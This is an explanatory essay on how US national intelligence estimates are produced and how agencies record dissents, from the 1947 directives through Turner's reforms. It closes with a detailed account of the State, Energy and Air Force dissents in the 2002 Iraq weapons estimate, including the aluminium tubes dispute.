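# Dissenting views and alternative analyses in US national intelligence estimates, and what they suggest for reporting divided expert judgment on AI risk

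## What a national intelligence estimate is and how it is written

A national intelligence estimate is a formal joint judgment by US intelligence agencies on an uncertain question, such as whether a foreign government is building a nuclear weapon or how long a regime is likely to last. The agencies write it for the president, senior officials and Congress. The intelligence community consists of eighteen government organisations that collect or analyse intelligence. The National Intelligence Council, an office of senior specialists under the Director of National Intelligence, runs the drafting and gets the agencies to argue over the text. The National Intelligence Council (2007) ranks estimates as the community's most authoritative written judgments on national security.

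Estimates deal with events abroad. Best (2010) notes in *Intelligence Estimates*, a guide for members of Congress, that they do not compare American forces with foreign ones and do not usually take account of the details of American plans. Most of them look ahead, though their writers have long resisted the word "prediction". Clark, who drafted estimates for years, distinguishes estimating from prophecy in *Notes on Estimating*. An estimator starts with what is unknown about the present, identifies the points at which events could turn, and admits ignorance where the evidence runs out, while a prophet skips these steps and goes straight to the outcome. The first estimate in the series, dated 3 November 1950, looked only a few weeks ahead, covering communist armed action in the Philippines during that month.

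### Who asks for an estimate and who reads it

Senior officials, military leaders and the chairs of congressional committees can request an estimate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, and the National Intelligence Council can start one unprompted. The Director of National Intelligence authorises the work. Congress asked informally for the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons and later required one on Iran in a defence law. The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of the House and Senate.

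Senior officials may not read a whole estimate. In *Change and Continuity*, Kojm (2015) looked back on his five years as chairman of the National Intelligence Council. When he arrived in 2009, the average estimate was 68 pages long, up from 36 three years earlier, and former officials kept telling him that nobody senior had time to read that much. He limited estimates to 20 pages of analysis, preceded by three pages of key judgments, which summarize the main conclusions. A White House official had assured him that the president would read 20 pages on an important topic. Even so, Kojm thought the key judgments were the only part that all senior readers were likely to see. A qualification that appears only on page 15 may therefore never reach the people making the decision.

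An estimate takes longer to produce than most intelligence reports. The president gets the best-known daily report, the President's Daily Brief, each morning. It covers what is new and what it may mean. The National Intelligence Council also issues joint papers that are shorter than estimates, and by Kojm's time these made up most of its output. A "sense of the community" memorandum, for example, fills exactly the front and back of one sheet of paper. Kojm or his deputy could approve any Council paper except an estimate on his own authority. Estimates had to go before the National Intelligence Board, which the Director chairs and on which the agencies sit.

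Insiders disagree about whether estimates are worth the effort. Best quotes a 2004 review by former senior intelligence officials who found that estimates rarely contain new analysis, since the drafters are usually compiling their own earlier work. Ford (1993), a former acting chairman of the Council who writes sympathetically about estimates, concedes in *Estimative Intelligence* that US policy at any one time does not rest directly on them. But officials told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that the process reveals and clarifies disagreements. Both views can be right, because an estimate may contain nothing new to a specialist and still require the agencies to agree on common wording or admit that they cannot.

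### From request to approval

The system dates from the autumn of 1950. US intelligence had failed to give clear warning of North Korea's invasion of the South, and then of China's entry into the war. General Walter Bedell Smith, the new Director of Central Intelligence, set up an Office of National Estimates inside the CIA. Its staff drafted each paper using contributions from the other agencies. A board of senior figures, which at first included professors, a lawyer, a general and an admiral, reviewed the draft before representatives of the other agencies saw it. The office produced more than 1,500 estimates in 23 years. An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and the big papers on the Soviet military often took six to eight months. During the Suez crisis of 1956, one official drafted an estimate in about half an hour, and the agency heads cleared it around midnight.

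The estimate legally belonged to the Director. The heads of the other agencies met with him to approve the final text, and they could try to persuade him but could not outvote him, even if they all disagreed with him. An agency head who still objected could put a dissent on the record, under rules that changed over time.

National intelligence officers, each responsible for a region or subject, replaced the old office in 1973, and in 1979 they became the National Intelligence Council. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made a larger change by splitting the Director of Central Intelligence's two jobs, head of the CIA and head of the whole intelligence community. Until then, the person who issued the estimate also ran the agency that did most of the research and drafting. The Council now answers to a Director of National Intelligence, who does not run the CIA and is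 legally responsible for the integrity of the analysis.

Estimates still need the Director's approval and go out under the Director's name. The CIA still has more analysts than any other agency and covers the widest range of subjects, so Best expected it to remain heavily involved in drafting.

The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme shows the stages in order. In *CIA Support to Policymakers*, Treverton (2013) reconstructed its history from public documents and interviews.

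1. **Request.** The Council decided in late 2006 to update its ageing assessment of Iran. Members of Congress, worried that the administration was preparing for war, then made a comprehensive estimate a legal requirement. The Council agreed to produce three separate papers to keep the task manageable.
2. **Terms of reference.** One or two national intelligence officers write an outline and send it round the agencies for comment. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, this document fixes the key questions, the division of drafting work and the schedule.
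3. **Drafting.** Someone on the Council's staff may write the text, but more often an analyst on loan from another agency does so, usually from the CIA. After the errors over Iraq, the Council also required the agencies that had collected the intelligence to review formally any of their sources that the draft relied on.
4. **Coordination.** Each agency reads the draft separately. Their representatives then meet and go through it line by line. The Iran paper needed several rounds of this, each lasting several days. Tempers can fray: at a session in the 1990s an agency's representative demanded to know whom the Council's editor represented, and the editor replied, "I represent the English language."
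5. **Approval.** The heads of the agencies consider the text at the National Intelligence Board, and the Director approves it.

The Iran estimate nearly went through these stages with a different conclusion. In early June 2007, Thomas Fingar, then the Council's chairman, received a draft that essentially repeated the 2005 judgment that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Before the Board met, new intelligence came in, and the team rechecked its work. The November 2007 version opened with the judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

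A footnote to that first sentence explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant weapon design and covert uranium work, and left out the declared civil enrichment that most worried the White House. The next clause added that Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open. When the administration released the key judgments that December, the public argument ran past both qualifications, although they stood at the very top of the document. (The footnote was a definition by the drafters. In older estimates, "footnote" often means an agency's dissent.)

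It is uncertain how well this process works now. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* describes heavy staff cuts at the Director's office in 2025 and 2026, the departure of several senior Council staff, and the Council's move to the Director's headquarters. In November 2026, Reuters quoted officials as saying that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council (the story ran in The Jerusalem Post as *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*). A CIA spokesperson responded that the agency "participates fully". If the officials are right, the Council has lost the agency it has always relied on most for drafting.

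### The agencies and what each knows best

Seven of the 18 organisations matter most for the disputes in later estimates.

| Agency | Where it sits | What it knows best |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Independent | Reports from human sources abroad; analysis across the widest range of subjects |
| Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) | State Department | Foreign politics and diplomacy |
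| Energy Department's intelligence office | Energy Department | Nuclear weapons and the technology for making their material, with help from the national laboratories |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Justice Department | Foreign spies and terrorists inside the United States |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Foreign communications and other electronic signals |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Defense Department | Foreign armed forces and their weapons |
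| Air Force intelligence | Defense Department | Foreign aircraft, missiles and drones |

Agencies can comment on subjects outside these specialities. In the early years the drafters tried to confine each agency's contribution to its own field, but soon gave up. Air Force officers sent in sections on subjects far from aircraft, and the drafters accepted any agency's views on any part of the question, whether or not it had expertise there. So an agency's name beside a judgment does not by itself show that the agency has special knowledge of the point. Agencies also have interests, and Best observes that their institutional perspectives can shape the conclusions, for instance when a judgment about a foreign threat affects the size of American forces.

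### Likelihood and confidence

In March 1951 the drafters of an estimate on Yugoslavia wrote that an attack on the country should be considered "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who later ran the Office of National Estimates for some 15 years, began to wonder how readers understood the phrase, and he polled his own board, whose members had all approved the sentence. One put the odds of an attack at about 80 to 20, another at 20 to 80, and the rest fell in between.

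Kent tried for years to tie such words to numbers, against colleagues who found the exercise pedantic. His side eventually won. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that is still in force with later amendments, obliges analysts to express likelihood in one of two matching sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
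| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are wide, and some don't match how people ordinarily use the words. "Likely" begins at 55 percent, only a little better than a coin toss. According to a press account Griffin cites, a Council report from early 2026 judged that even a large-scale American assault would be "unlikely" to oust Iran's military and clerical establishment. If the drafters followed the table, they meant a 20 to 45 percent chance of success. A reader without the table might well have assumed a chance much closer to zero.

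Likelihood is how probable an event or state of affairs is. A confidence level, usually high, moderate or low, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. Under the directive, it may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive attaches no percentages to confidence levels.

Likelihood and confidence can vary independently. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can give heads an even chance with high confidence. An analyst with one informant of doubtful honesty may think a coup very likely but have low confidence in that judgment, because one more report could overturn it.

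At the start of the 2007 Iran estimate, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. The phrase described the strength of their evidence about a past event. They included no probability word, so readers had to infer how probable the agencies thought the halt was.

Analysts had not always explained such phrases. According to the National Intelligence University, confidence levels spread through estimates in the early 2000s, often without any definition, as in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. In the 2004 act, Congress required reviewers to check whether analysts expressed uncertainty and confidence properly. The 2007 estimate on Iran included a box explaining its terms for likelihood and confidence.

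The current directive goes further and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule is meant to keep hurried readers from blending the two into a vague impression of how worried to be. Instead of writing "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely," an analyst should write that an attack is likely, and then explain in a new sentence that confidence in this judgment is moderate because it depends on two sources, one of them untested.

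## The right to dissent and the rules for using it

An agency's right to dissent is older than the national intelligence estimate. In December 1947 the National Security Council issued its first intelligence directive, NSCID 1. It required intelligence going to the president and his senior advisers either to have the agencies' official concurrence or to carry "an agreed statement of substantial dissent", as quoted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1945–1950, Emergence of the Intelligence Establishment*. A directive of February 1946 had already set much the same rule.

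During the war, by contrast, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted fully agreed papers from their intelligence committee and had not allowed dissenting footnotes or rival texts in parallel columns. Kent (1994), in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, blames that policy for much of what was wrong with the papers, though he admits he had no first-hand knowledge of them.

The word "agreed" in the 1947 rule gave the other agencies some control over a dissent, because the dissenter had to settle the wording with them. The National Security Council's 1949 revision dropped the word, requiring only that an estimate without full concurrence carry "a statement of substantially differing opinions".

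### What counts as a dissent

A dissent is a statement in a finished estimate in which a named agency or official disagrees with the main text. Several other things resemble a dissent.

When agencies argue over a draft, a representative who cannot accept a passage may enter a reservation, which leaves the agency's position on it open. The head of the agency then decides whether to dissent, join another agency's objection or drop the matter. If the matter is dropped, readers of the estimate don't learn about the disagreement.

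An agency that abstains takes no position, perhaps because the subject lies outside its field. Its silence counts for neither side.

Agencies may also agree on a judgment and differ only in their confidence levels. For example, two agencies may both think a coup is likely but rate the evidence for it differently.

The closest comparison to an agency's dissent is a judge's, and people in the field have called the board of agency heads the "Supreme Court" of intelligence. But judges vote, and the majority's opinion becomes the court's. The agency heads took no formal votes, according to *The DCI's Role in Producing Strategic Intelligence Estimates* (Price, 1980), a study based on more than 50 interviews with officials. The main text also did not have to reflect the majority's view, so an agency could dissent from an estimate that most of the other agencies also thought wrong.

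### Why the text belonged to the director

An agency that can block an estimate has little use for a right to publish its disagreement. In the spring of 1947 the agency chiefs still expected the director to bring his business to them for approval. They did not accept that their role, as the CIA's *DCI Hillenkoetter* puts it, was to advise him and not to give consent. Price found that some estimates of the late 1940s were never formally issued because the Pentagon would not concur, and that the first one on Soviet military aims took two years.

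Lawrence Houston, the CIA's lawyer, read the National Security Act of 1947 as making the director alone responsible for estimates. Congress had investigated Pearl Harbor and learned that various departments held most of the information that could have warned of the attack, but nobody had put it together. It therefore wanted one person to be responsible. When Walter Bedell Smith became director in 1950, he read the agency heads a memorandum on the point. An early draft had based the approval of estimates on the heads' collective "responsibility". Houston objected, and the version Smith read used the word "judgment" instead.

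Some of the agencies' representatives took years to accept this. Kent recalls that when three agencies agreed with each other but not with the drafters, they would demand that their view go in the main text and the drafters' view in a footnote. The drafters refused because the law gave them no power to yield to a majority. Smith told the agency heads that he did not want to publish an estimate they all dissented from, but would do so if necessary.

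The director had the final say over the estimate's text, but he could not make an agency concur or stop it from recording its dissent in a footnote.

### Kent's argument for dissent

Kent thought that this arrangement prevented two kinds of failure. If every controversial estimate had needed wording that all the agencies could accept, the drafters would have bargained until only platitudes were left. If the director had instead forced his text on unwilling agencies, they would have rebelled and the joint system would have fallen apart. Because agencies could dissent, the director could publish a reasonably clear text, and an agency that disagreed could put its case beside it.

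The right to dissent removed only part of the danger of empty compromise. The CIA's *How National Intelligence Estimates Are Made*, an account for the general public from John McCone's time as director (1961–65), concedes that drafters often traded away small differences but maintains that they seldom if ever did so with crucial ones. Its argument is circular, because it takes compromise on a point as proof that the point was minor. Kent, who is more candid, writes that a representative regarded the footnote as "the very last place he wanted to be" and fought for changes to the text first. While the chairman was working out exactly where one agency disagreed, he usually had to weaken some crisp sentences to keep other agencies from dissenting too, so the threat of a dissent could make the text vaguer.

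By the late 1960s an estimate could be both vague and full of dissents. In June 1969 Laurence Lynn, of the National Security Council staff, told Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that the text on Soviet missile forces looked like "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions", according to Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*. Kissinger likewise found the text of the 1968 estimate bland, and thought the footnotes undercut the little it did say.

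The obstruction of the late 1940s suggests that Kent was right to fear rebellion. He also believed that an agency chief who could dissent in a footnote had less reason to take his complaint privately to the White House. In support, he tells of an Air Force general who interrupted a briefing to tell President Eisenhower that he disagreed with an estimate. Eisenhower asked whether the estimate had a footnote giving the general's view. It had none, and the director had never heard the objection. Eisenhower had the paper withdrawn so that the agencies could consider the point properly. Only the Air Force's intelligence chief supported the objection, and it went into a footnote.

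The story depends heavily on the president, and other presidents were readier to listen to people who came to them directly. A footnote also did not always satisfy the dissenter. In the mid-1970s General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, thought that estimates badly understated the Soviet threat. According to Price, William Colby, then director, heard him out at length and let him add footnotes and put new evidence in an appendix. Keegan still made his case at the White House in mid-1975, to President Ford and a board of outside advisers.

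Directors also forced agreement more often than Kent's account implies. According to Price, Smith overruled dissents that he thought poorly reasoned, and Richard Helms, director from 1966 to 1973, sometimes ended an argument by cutting the disputed point, which left nothing to dissent from. The agencies complained but kept taking part, so Kent probably overstated how quickly the system would have collapsed without dissent.

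A better argument for the right, which Kent does not make, is that a dissent can preserve a judgment when the director himself is under pressure to remove it. The draft of the 1969 estimate on Soviet missile forces included a paragraph with the judgment that the Soviet Union was highly unlikely to try to acquire the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first. An assistant to Defence Secretary Melvin Laird objected that this contradicted Laird's public statements, and Helms, the director, deleted the paragraph. The State Department's representative then put it back as a dissent, which preserved the judgment when the drafters' good faith could not have.

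Dissent has a drawback for readers too. According to the CIA account, a badly split paper makes policymakers settle the dispute themselves, though they are less prepared to do so than intelligence officers. This is a fair objection to an estimate with a dissent on every page, but a weaker one to a single dissent on a central question, where omitting it would hide from policymakers that the specialists are divided.

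### The customary rules

After the word "agreed" was removed from the directive, custom governed what a dissenter could write. Dissenters controlled their own footnotes, and one director said a footnote could contain the Lord's Prayer. Kent and some of his colleagues regretted that dissenters had so much freedom. They thought a dissent should define the difference of opinion as precisely as possible, and that it was in both sides' interest for both texts to be clear.

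Some limits developed anyway. One dissenter wrote a footnote of several hundred words to a passage in an estimate on the Soviet military. A shorter version of the passage appeared in the conclusions at the front, and he wanted the whole footnote there too, where busy readers would see it. The chairman objected that it might be as long as all the conclusions put together. He had the dissenter write a short version for the front that referred readers to the full one inside. That was a reasonable layout, but it left the dissenter's reasons least detailed in the part most people would read. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons had the same problem.

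Dissenters were also discouraged from pointing out that the other agencies had later accepted a view they had once rejected. Readers lost useful evidence as a result, since an agency's record on a question helps them judge its next dissent on it.

Footnotes that attacked colleagues were also unwelcome. Allen Dulles, the director from 1953 to 1961, told one dissenter that the director would have to answer such a footnote with his own, which would invite another, and so on. But dissenters learned that they could be quite rude if they began with "It is the opinion of" followed by their title.

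For years estimates identified dissenters only by title. In 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, read some dissents by the armed services' intelligence chiefs and asked the director, "Who is this nameless dissenter?" From that November estimates also printed dissenters' names, which made a particular person answerable for each objection.

Only agencies, not their individual experts, had the right to dissent. After the Defense Intelligence Agency began work in 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted it to speak for the whole Pentagon. John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, feared that he would hear fewer conflicting views. Under a 1964 compromise, the Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence chiefs lost their seats on the US Intelligence Board but kept the right to dissent.

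The CIA's own analysts had no such protection, because the director who issued the estimates also ran their agency. In 1963 the agencies disagreed about the Tallinn Line, a set of Soviet installations. The Army thought they were the start of a missile defence, and the CIA thought they were meant to shoot down aircraft. McCone sided with the Army and had the text rewritten. The Navy and the State Department dissented with views similar to the CIA's, but CIA analysts told Price that "the specificity of their view was lost". McCone turned out to be wrong, and the CIA's position was back in the main text a year later.

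This case also counts against the CIA account's claim that agencies almost always dissent about things nobody can know, because the installations already existed and someone in Moscow knew their purpose.

In 1974 the director's deputy did enter a dissent on the CIA's behalf, and the director accepted it. The 2004 act removed the reason for the restriction by separating the two jobs. But if an agency's analysts split six to four and its head sides with the six, the estimate gives the majority's view as the agency's opinion and doesn't show the split.

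### Two awkward cases

In February 1956 the agencies considered how Arab states would react if the United States sent arms to Israel. The draft predicted very strong and united opposition to any such help, and every agency head except Allen Dulles agreed. He accepted the prediction for a large shipment, but thought there was an even chance of avoiding the worst consequences if the arms were moderate in quantity and mostly defensive.

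No one else took Dulles's side. The rules would have forced all his colleagues to dissent from his text, and he could not dissent from it himself. Kent describes how Dulles resolved this with good humour, inviting the others to put their view in paragraph 5, beginning "The majority of the members", and giving his own in paragraph 6.

Strictly speaking, neither paragraph was a dissent, because the estimate had no single main text on the point. But readers learned more than they would have from a footnote, since they could see what each side thought and that the director stood alone. The usual layout would have presented the director's opinion as the estimate's finding and everyone else's as the exception. No one learned who was right, because Washington did not send the arms in those circumstances.

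McCone handled a similar disagreement differently in September 1962. He suspected that the Soviet Union might put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but the drafters thought it unlikely. He pressed them by cable from his honeymoon in France, and when they held to their view, he let the estimate go out unchanged. The estimate was wrong, and because it carried no dissents, readers could not tell that McCone, in whose name it was issued, disagreed with it.

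In April 1962, Roger Hilsman, who ran INR, the State Department's intelligence office, dissented from an estimate on the consequences of possible American actions in Laos. At a White House meeting, he had heard President Kennedy say something about Laos that Hilsman thought made the estimate irrelevant and perhaps offensive to the president. He first asked the board to withdraw it, but General Marshall Carter, chairing in McCone's absence, refused. When Hilsman threatened to go back to the White House for an order, Carter replied, "Roger, why don't you put that sword back in the scabbard?" and told him that he could dissent from the whole paper if he liked.

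The estimate's cover recorded that the board concurred, except for the State Department's intelligence director, whose reasons for dissenting filled almost 1,000 words at the end. Carter's ruling showed that the right to dissent did not let an agency stop an estimate, even if it rejected every line.

Whether Hilsman used the right properly is harder to judge. A dissent is supposed to dispute the estimate's claims about the world. By Kent's account, Hilsman objected because the estimate no longer suited the president's policy, which is no reason to think it wrong. But Kent was on the other side of the argument, plainly found Hilsman tiresome, and does not say what the 1,000 words argued, so they may have contained a serious case against the estimate.

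### From the footnote to the main text

Dissents were mostly short in the 1950s. They grew longer in the 1960s, especially in the yearly estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. Officials told Price that in the 1965 estimate of Soviet missile and bomber forces, the dissents were longer than the text and the evidence for them had to go into appendices. In one place, the three armed services dissented from the text, and the Defense Intelligence Agency then dissented from their footnote.

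The pressure for change came from readers. In November 1969 Helms sent senior officials a questionnaire about the military estimates, and Secretary of State William Rogers asked for more discussion of the agencies' fundamental differences, as Pulcini recounts. Early in 1970 Kissinger asked Helms to try new ways of presenting them. He wanted the competing views in the main text, with the evidence for each and the reasons for rejecting any of them. Kissinger wanted to choose between the agencies' views himself, a job the CIA account had described as a burden on policymakers.

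The 1970 estimate of Soviet missile and bomber forces put a few alternative views in the main text but still had footnotes, one of them a page long. At over 100 pages, it was more than twice as long as earlier versions. In 1973 Colby abolished the Office of National Estimates, partly to weaken the habit of consensus. Pulcini notes that the 1975 estimate gave dissenting agencies more room, though the intelligence community did not fully approve of the result. By 1976, according to Price, an estimate might give the majority view in one paragraph and the rival view in italics in the next, while footnotes remained for narrower points.

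Stansfield Turner, who became director in 1977, went furthest by nearly eliminating footnotes from these estimates and presenting the agencies' competing positions side by side, paragraph by paragraph. To keep the estimates readable, he told his staff to reduce the alternatives to a few. He questioned Pentagon analysts about their objections, sometimes raised them with the head of their service, and occasionally rejected an alternative.

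So dissents became more prominent, but dissenters lost some control over whether their views were printed. Under the old custom, an agency could insist on a footnote, in its own words, about any substantial disagreement. In Turner's system, the director had much more say over which disagreements were important enough to print, and his critics complained that he tinkered with the estimates. His approach suits a reader with 20 minutes if the director can recognise which minority views matter. McCone's experience with the Tallinn Line suggests that directors sometimes misjudge this.

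The footnote did not disappear for good, either. In 2005 a presidential commission recommended that analysts flag their disagreements clearly. Carlin (2005), who had headed INR's Northeast Asia division until 2002, replied that the idea comes up now and again and "rarely seems to work". He was still describing dissents in footnotes to assessments on key issues.

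## The three dissents in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

On 1 October 2002, less than six months before the United States invaded Iraq, the National Intelligence Council issued *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). The estimate included three dissents, each in a different format. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) used a boxed text to dispute parts of the case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the Energy Department disputed parts of that case in one bracketed sentence. Air Force intelligence used a bullet point to dispute a judgment about Iraqi drones.

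The agencies wrote the estimate in a hurry. In mid-September, senators who expected to vote soon on a resolution about Iraq asked for it. The agencies' analysts met to debate the draft on 25 September, and the final text came out six days later. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Council's staff saved time by building the text from existing papers. They took the passage on the most disputed evidence, a set of aluminium tubes, from a CIA paper, so analysts who disagreed with the CIA about the tubes had to dissent from the main text.

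The key judgments began with the flat statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, followed by the judgment that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Most agencies also judged that Iraq was "reconstituting" its nuclear programme, meaning that it was restoring the ability to enrich uranium that it had lost after the Gulf War of 1991. In their earlier joint papers, the agencies had written that Iraq did not appear to have reconstituted the programme.

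### What each dissent said and where it stood

INR's dissent appeared in a box of about 330 words at the end of the key judgments, and a note in the opening paragraph pointed readers to it. INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, and it thought Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to maintain and acquire the relevant capabilities. But it did not see "a compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to get a weapon. "Iraq may be doing so," INR wrote, but it found the evidence inadequate to support that judgment. INR therefore declined to say when such a programme had begun or when it might succeed. The main text put the start at about December 1998, when UN inspectors left Iraq, and success at 2007 to 2009.

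The second half of the box dealt with the tubes. INR called them central to the case for a revived nuclear programme, but thought Iraq far more likely to want them for artillery rockets. It relied on the Energy Department's technical experts and added reasons of its own, including the very large number of tubes Iraq wanted, the way Iraq had tested them, and Iraq's unusual carelessness about secrecy.

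INR disagreed with so much of the nuclear section that it put its objections in boxes instead of contesting each passage. In its second box, a two-page one for the body of the estimate, INR called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Council's staff then moved the discussion of the tubes to an annex and split the second box in two. They mistakenly moved the sentence about uranium to the annex with the part about the tubes, and INR's analysts did not notice when they checked the draft. As a result, the uranium claims appeared on page 24 and INR's doubts about them on page 84.

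Readers could not see that INR's objection had already helped keep the uranium claims out of the key judgments. At the September meeting, someone suggested adding them as another sign of a revived programme, but INR's analyst objected and nobody argued hard for the idea. The officer in charge recalled proposing to keep the claims in the body of the paper for completeness, so that "nobody can say we didn't connect the dots."

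The Energy Department's 22-word dissent in the key judgments came in brackets after a bullet point that listed the tubes among the "compelling evidence" of a revived programme. Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme but assessed that the tubes "probably are not part of the program". It gave no reasons there; its reasons were in the annex. According to the page references in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), Energy's sentence was on page 6 and INR's box on pages 8 and 9.

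The Air Force's dissent was two sentences (51 words) among the bullet points on drones. Its intelligence director did not agree that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. He wrote that the new drone's small size strongly suggested a reconnaissance role, though it could also deliver such agents.

### The dispute over the tubes

A uranium bomb needs metal rich in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. A gas centrifuge concentrates this isotope by spinning uranium gas at very high speed inside a thin-walled tube called a rotor. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so a plant links thousands of them.

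In early 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6 aluminium, a very hard, strong alloy. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose because they could have nuclear uses. On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department replied the next day that they were more likely meant for a conventional weapon, though its analysts had not yet found an Iraqi weapon that the tubes fitted.

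Within a month they had found one. Iraq made an 81-millimetre rocket at its Nasser plant, and in 1996 it had told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, what material it used for the rocket's tubes. Iraq had 160,000 of the tubes in 1989 and still had more than 66,000 in 1996.

The CIA thought the new tubes resembled two old centrifuge designs. Jesse Beams had developed one in the United States during the Second World War, and Gernot Zippe had developed the other in the 1950s. The Senate Intelligence Committee later assembled the measurements:

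| | Tubes Iraq tried to buy | Tubes for Iraq's Nasser rocket | Zippe's rotor (closest version) | Beams's rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | a different aluminium alloy | a different aluminium alloy |

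The tubes matched the rocket in every respect. They were close to Zippe's rotor in inner diameter and to Beams's in length and wall thickness, but no single centrifuge had all three measurements. At the September meeting, Energy Department analysts asked which design Iraq was allegedly building. The CIA's analyst answered that the Iraqis were "tricky" and declined to speculate.

A similar chart in the estimate omitted the rocket tubes and gave the wall thickness of Zippe's rotor as 2.8 millimetres. When Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, he said that none of his designs had walls thicker than 1 millimetre.

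Energy's experts thought the tubes would make bad centrifuges. The walls were three times too thick, which would make each rotor three times as heavy and require Iraq to design a new suspension to carry it. The tubes were about half as wide as the rotor of the prototype Iraq had tested before the Gulf War. Aluminium would perform about half as well as the special steel and carbon fibre Iraq had worked with then, so a plant would need twice as many machines. Iraq already had full drawings for the carbon-fibre design, and nobody had enriched uranium on a production scale with either of the older designs. One Energy analyst thought that if Iraq meant to build centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes."

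The number of tubes also looked too high for a centrifuge program. Energy calculated that 10,000 to 20,000 tubes would be enough to produce uranium for two weapons a year. Building 60,000 centrifuges would take Iraq well over a decade, even if it finished 20 good ones a day. The committee also received no reports that Iraq was buying the thousands of end caps and bearings that the centrifuges would need. The CIA replied that Iraq habitually bought more than it needed and might expect to throw many tubes away.

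The CIA's best argument was that Iraq wanted tighter tolerances than rockets normally need, meaning that the finished tubes could differ less from the measurements in the order. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's office for foreign conventional weapons, agreed that tubes like these were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. Its support made the CIA's analysts more confident because the office was expected to know about rockets.

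But the Center's analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser rocket and had not read Energy's papers on it. Pentagon engineers who worked on American rockets told the Senate committee's staff that the alloy was a common and cheap choice and that the tubes were "perfectly usable". They added that inexperienced engineers tend to ask for more precision than they need. Yet some of the tolerances were two to five times looser than Energy expected for a centrifuge. Iraq would also have had to machine the walls down to make usable rotors, wasting much of the precision it had requested.

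The CIA could have checked this. The Iraqis had copied their rocket from the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested finding out the Medusa's exact specifications. According to the Iraq *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the Silberman-Robb commission, which President Bush had asked to investigate the failure, the CIA turned the idea down in early September 2002 because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

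The CIA's tests of the tubes had a similar flaw. The estimate included the result of one test, in which a tube spun at 60,000 revolutions a minute. In later tests, which the CIA reported in early 2003, only one sample out of 31 reached the working speed of 90,000 without visible damage, and it ran for 65 minutes, whereas a centrifuge has to run for years. When the Senate committee's staff asked why the CIA had not involved the Energy Department, the CIA's centrifuge analyst replied, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

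The CIA still had some grounds for its view. In 1991 inspectors had discovered that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than US agencies had believed, and the analysts did not want to be fooled again. They argued that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor, and the only centrifuges it had built without much foreign help had thick aluminium rotors. Every agency, including Energy, agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuges. The Silberman-Robb commission found the majority completely wrong about the tubes' suitability for rockets, but thought their suitability for centrifuges was a closer question. However, the agencies had to judge what Iraq intended, and because the tubes exactly fitted an existing rocket, their possible use in centrifuges was weak evidence that Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

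### Dissent from the conclusion and dissent from the reasons

The agencies' answers to the two nuclear questions produced three positions:

| Agency | Are the tubes for centrifuges? | Is Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, DIA and most others | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes |
| INR | No | Not shown |

INR dissented from the conclusion because it considered the main judgment unproven. The Department of Energy dissented from the reasons, accepting the main judgment but rejecting evidence that other agencies offered for it. The Air Force also dissented from a conclusion, though a much narrower one.

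Only INR dissented from the conclusion on the nuclear programme, but both INR and the Department of Energy, which had the most expertise in centrifuges, dissented on the main evidence, the tubes. Energy officials told the Senate committee that the vast majority of nuclear experts in the department and its laboratories disagreed with the CIA about the tubes. The two dissents on the tubes were not fully independent, because INR had relied partly on Energy's analysis.

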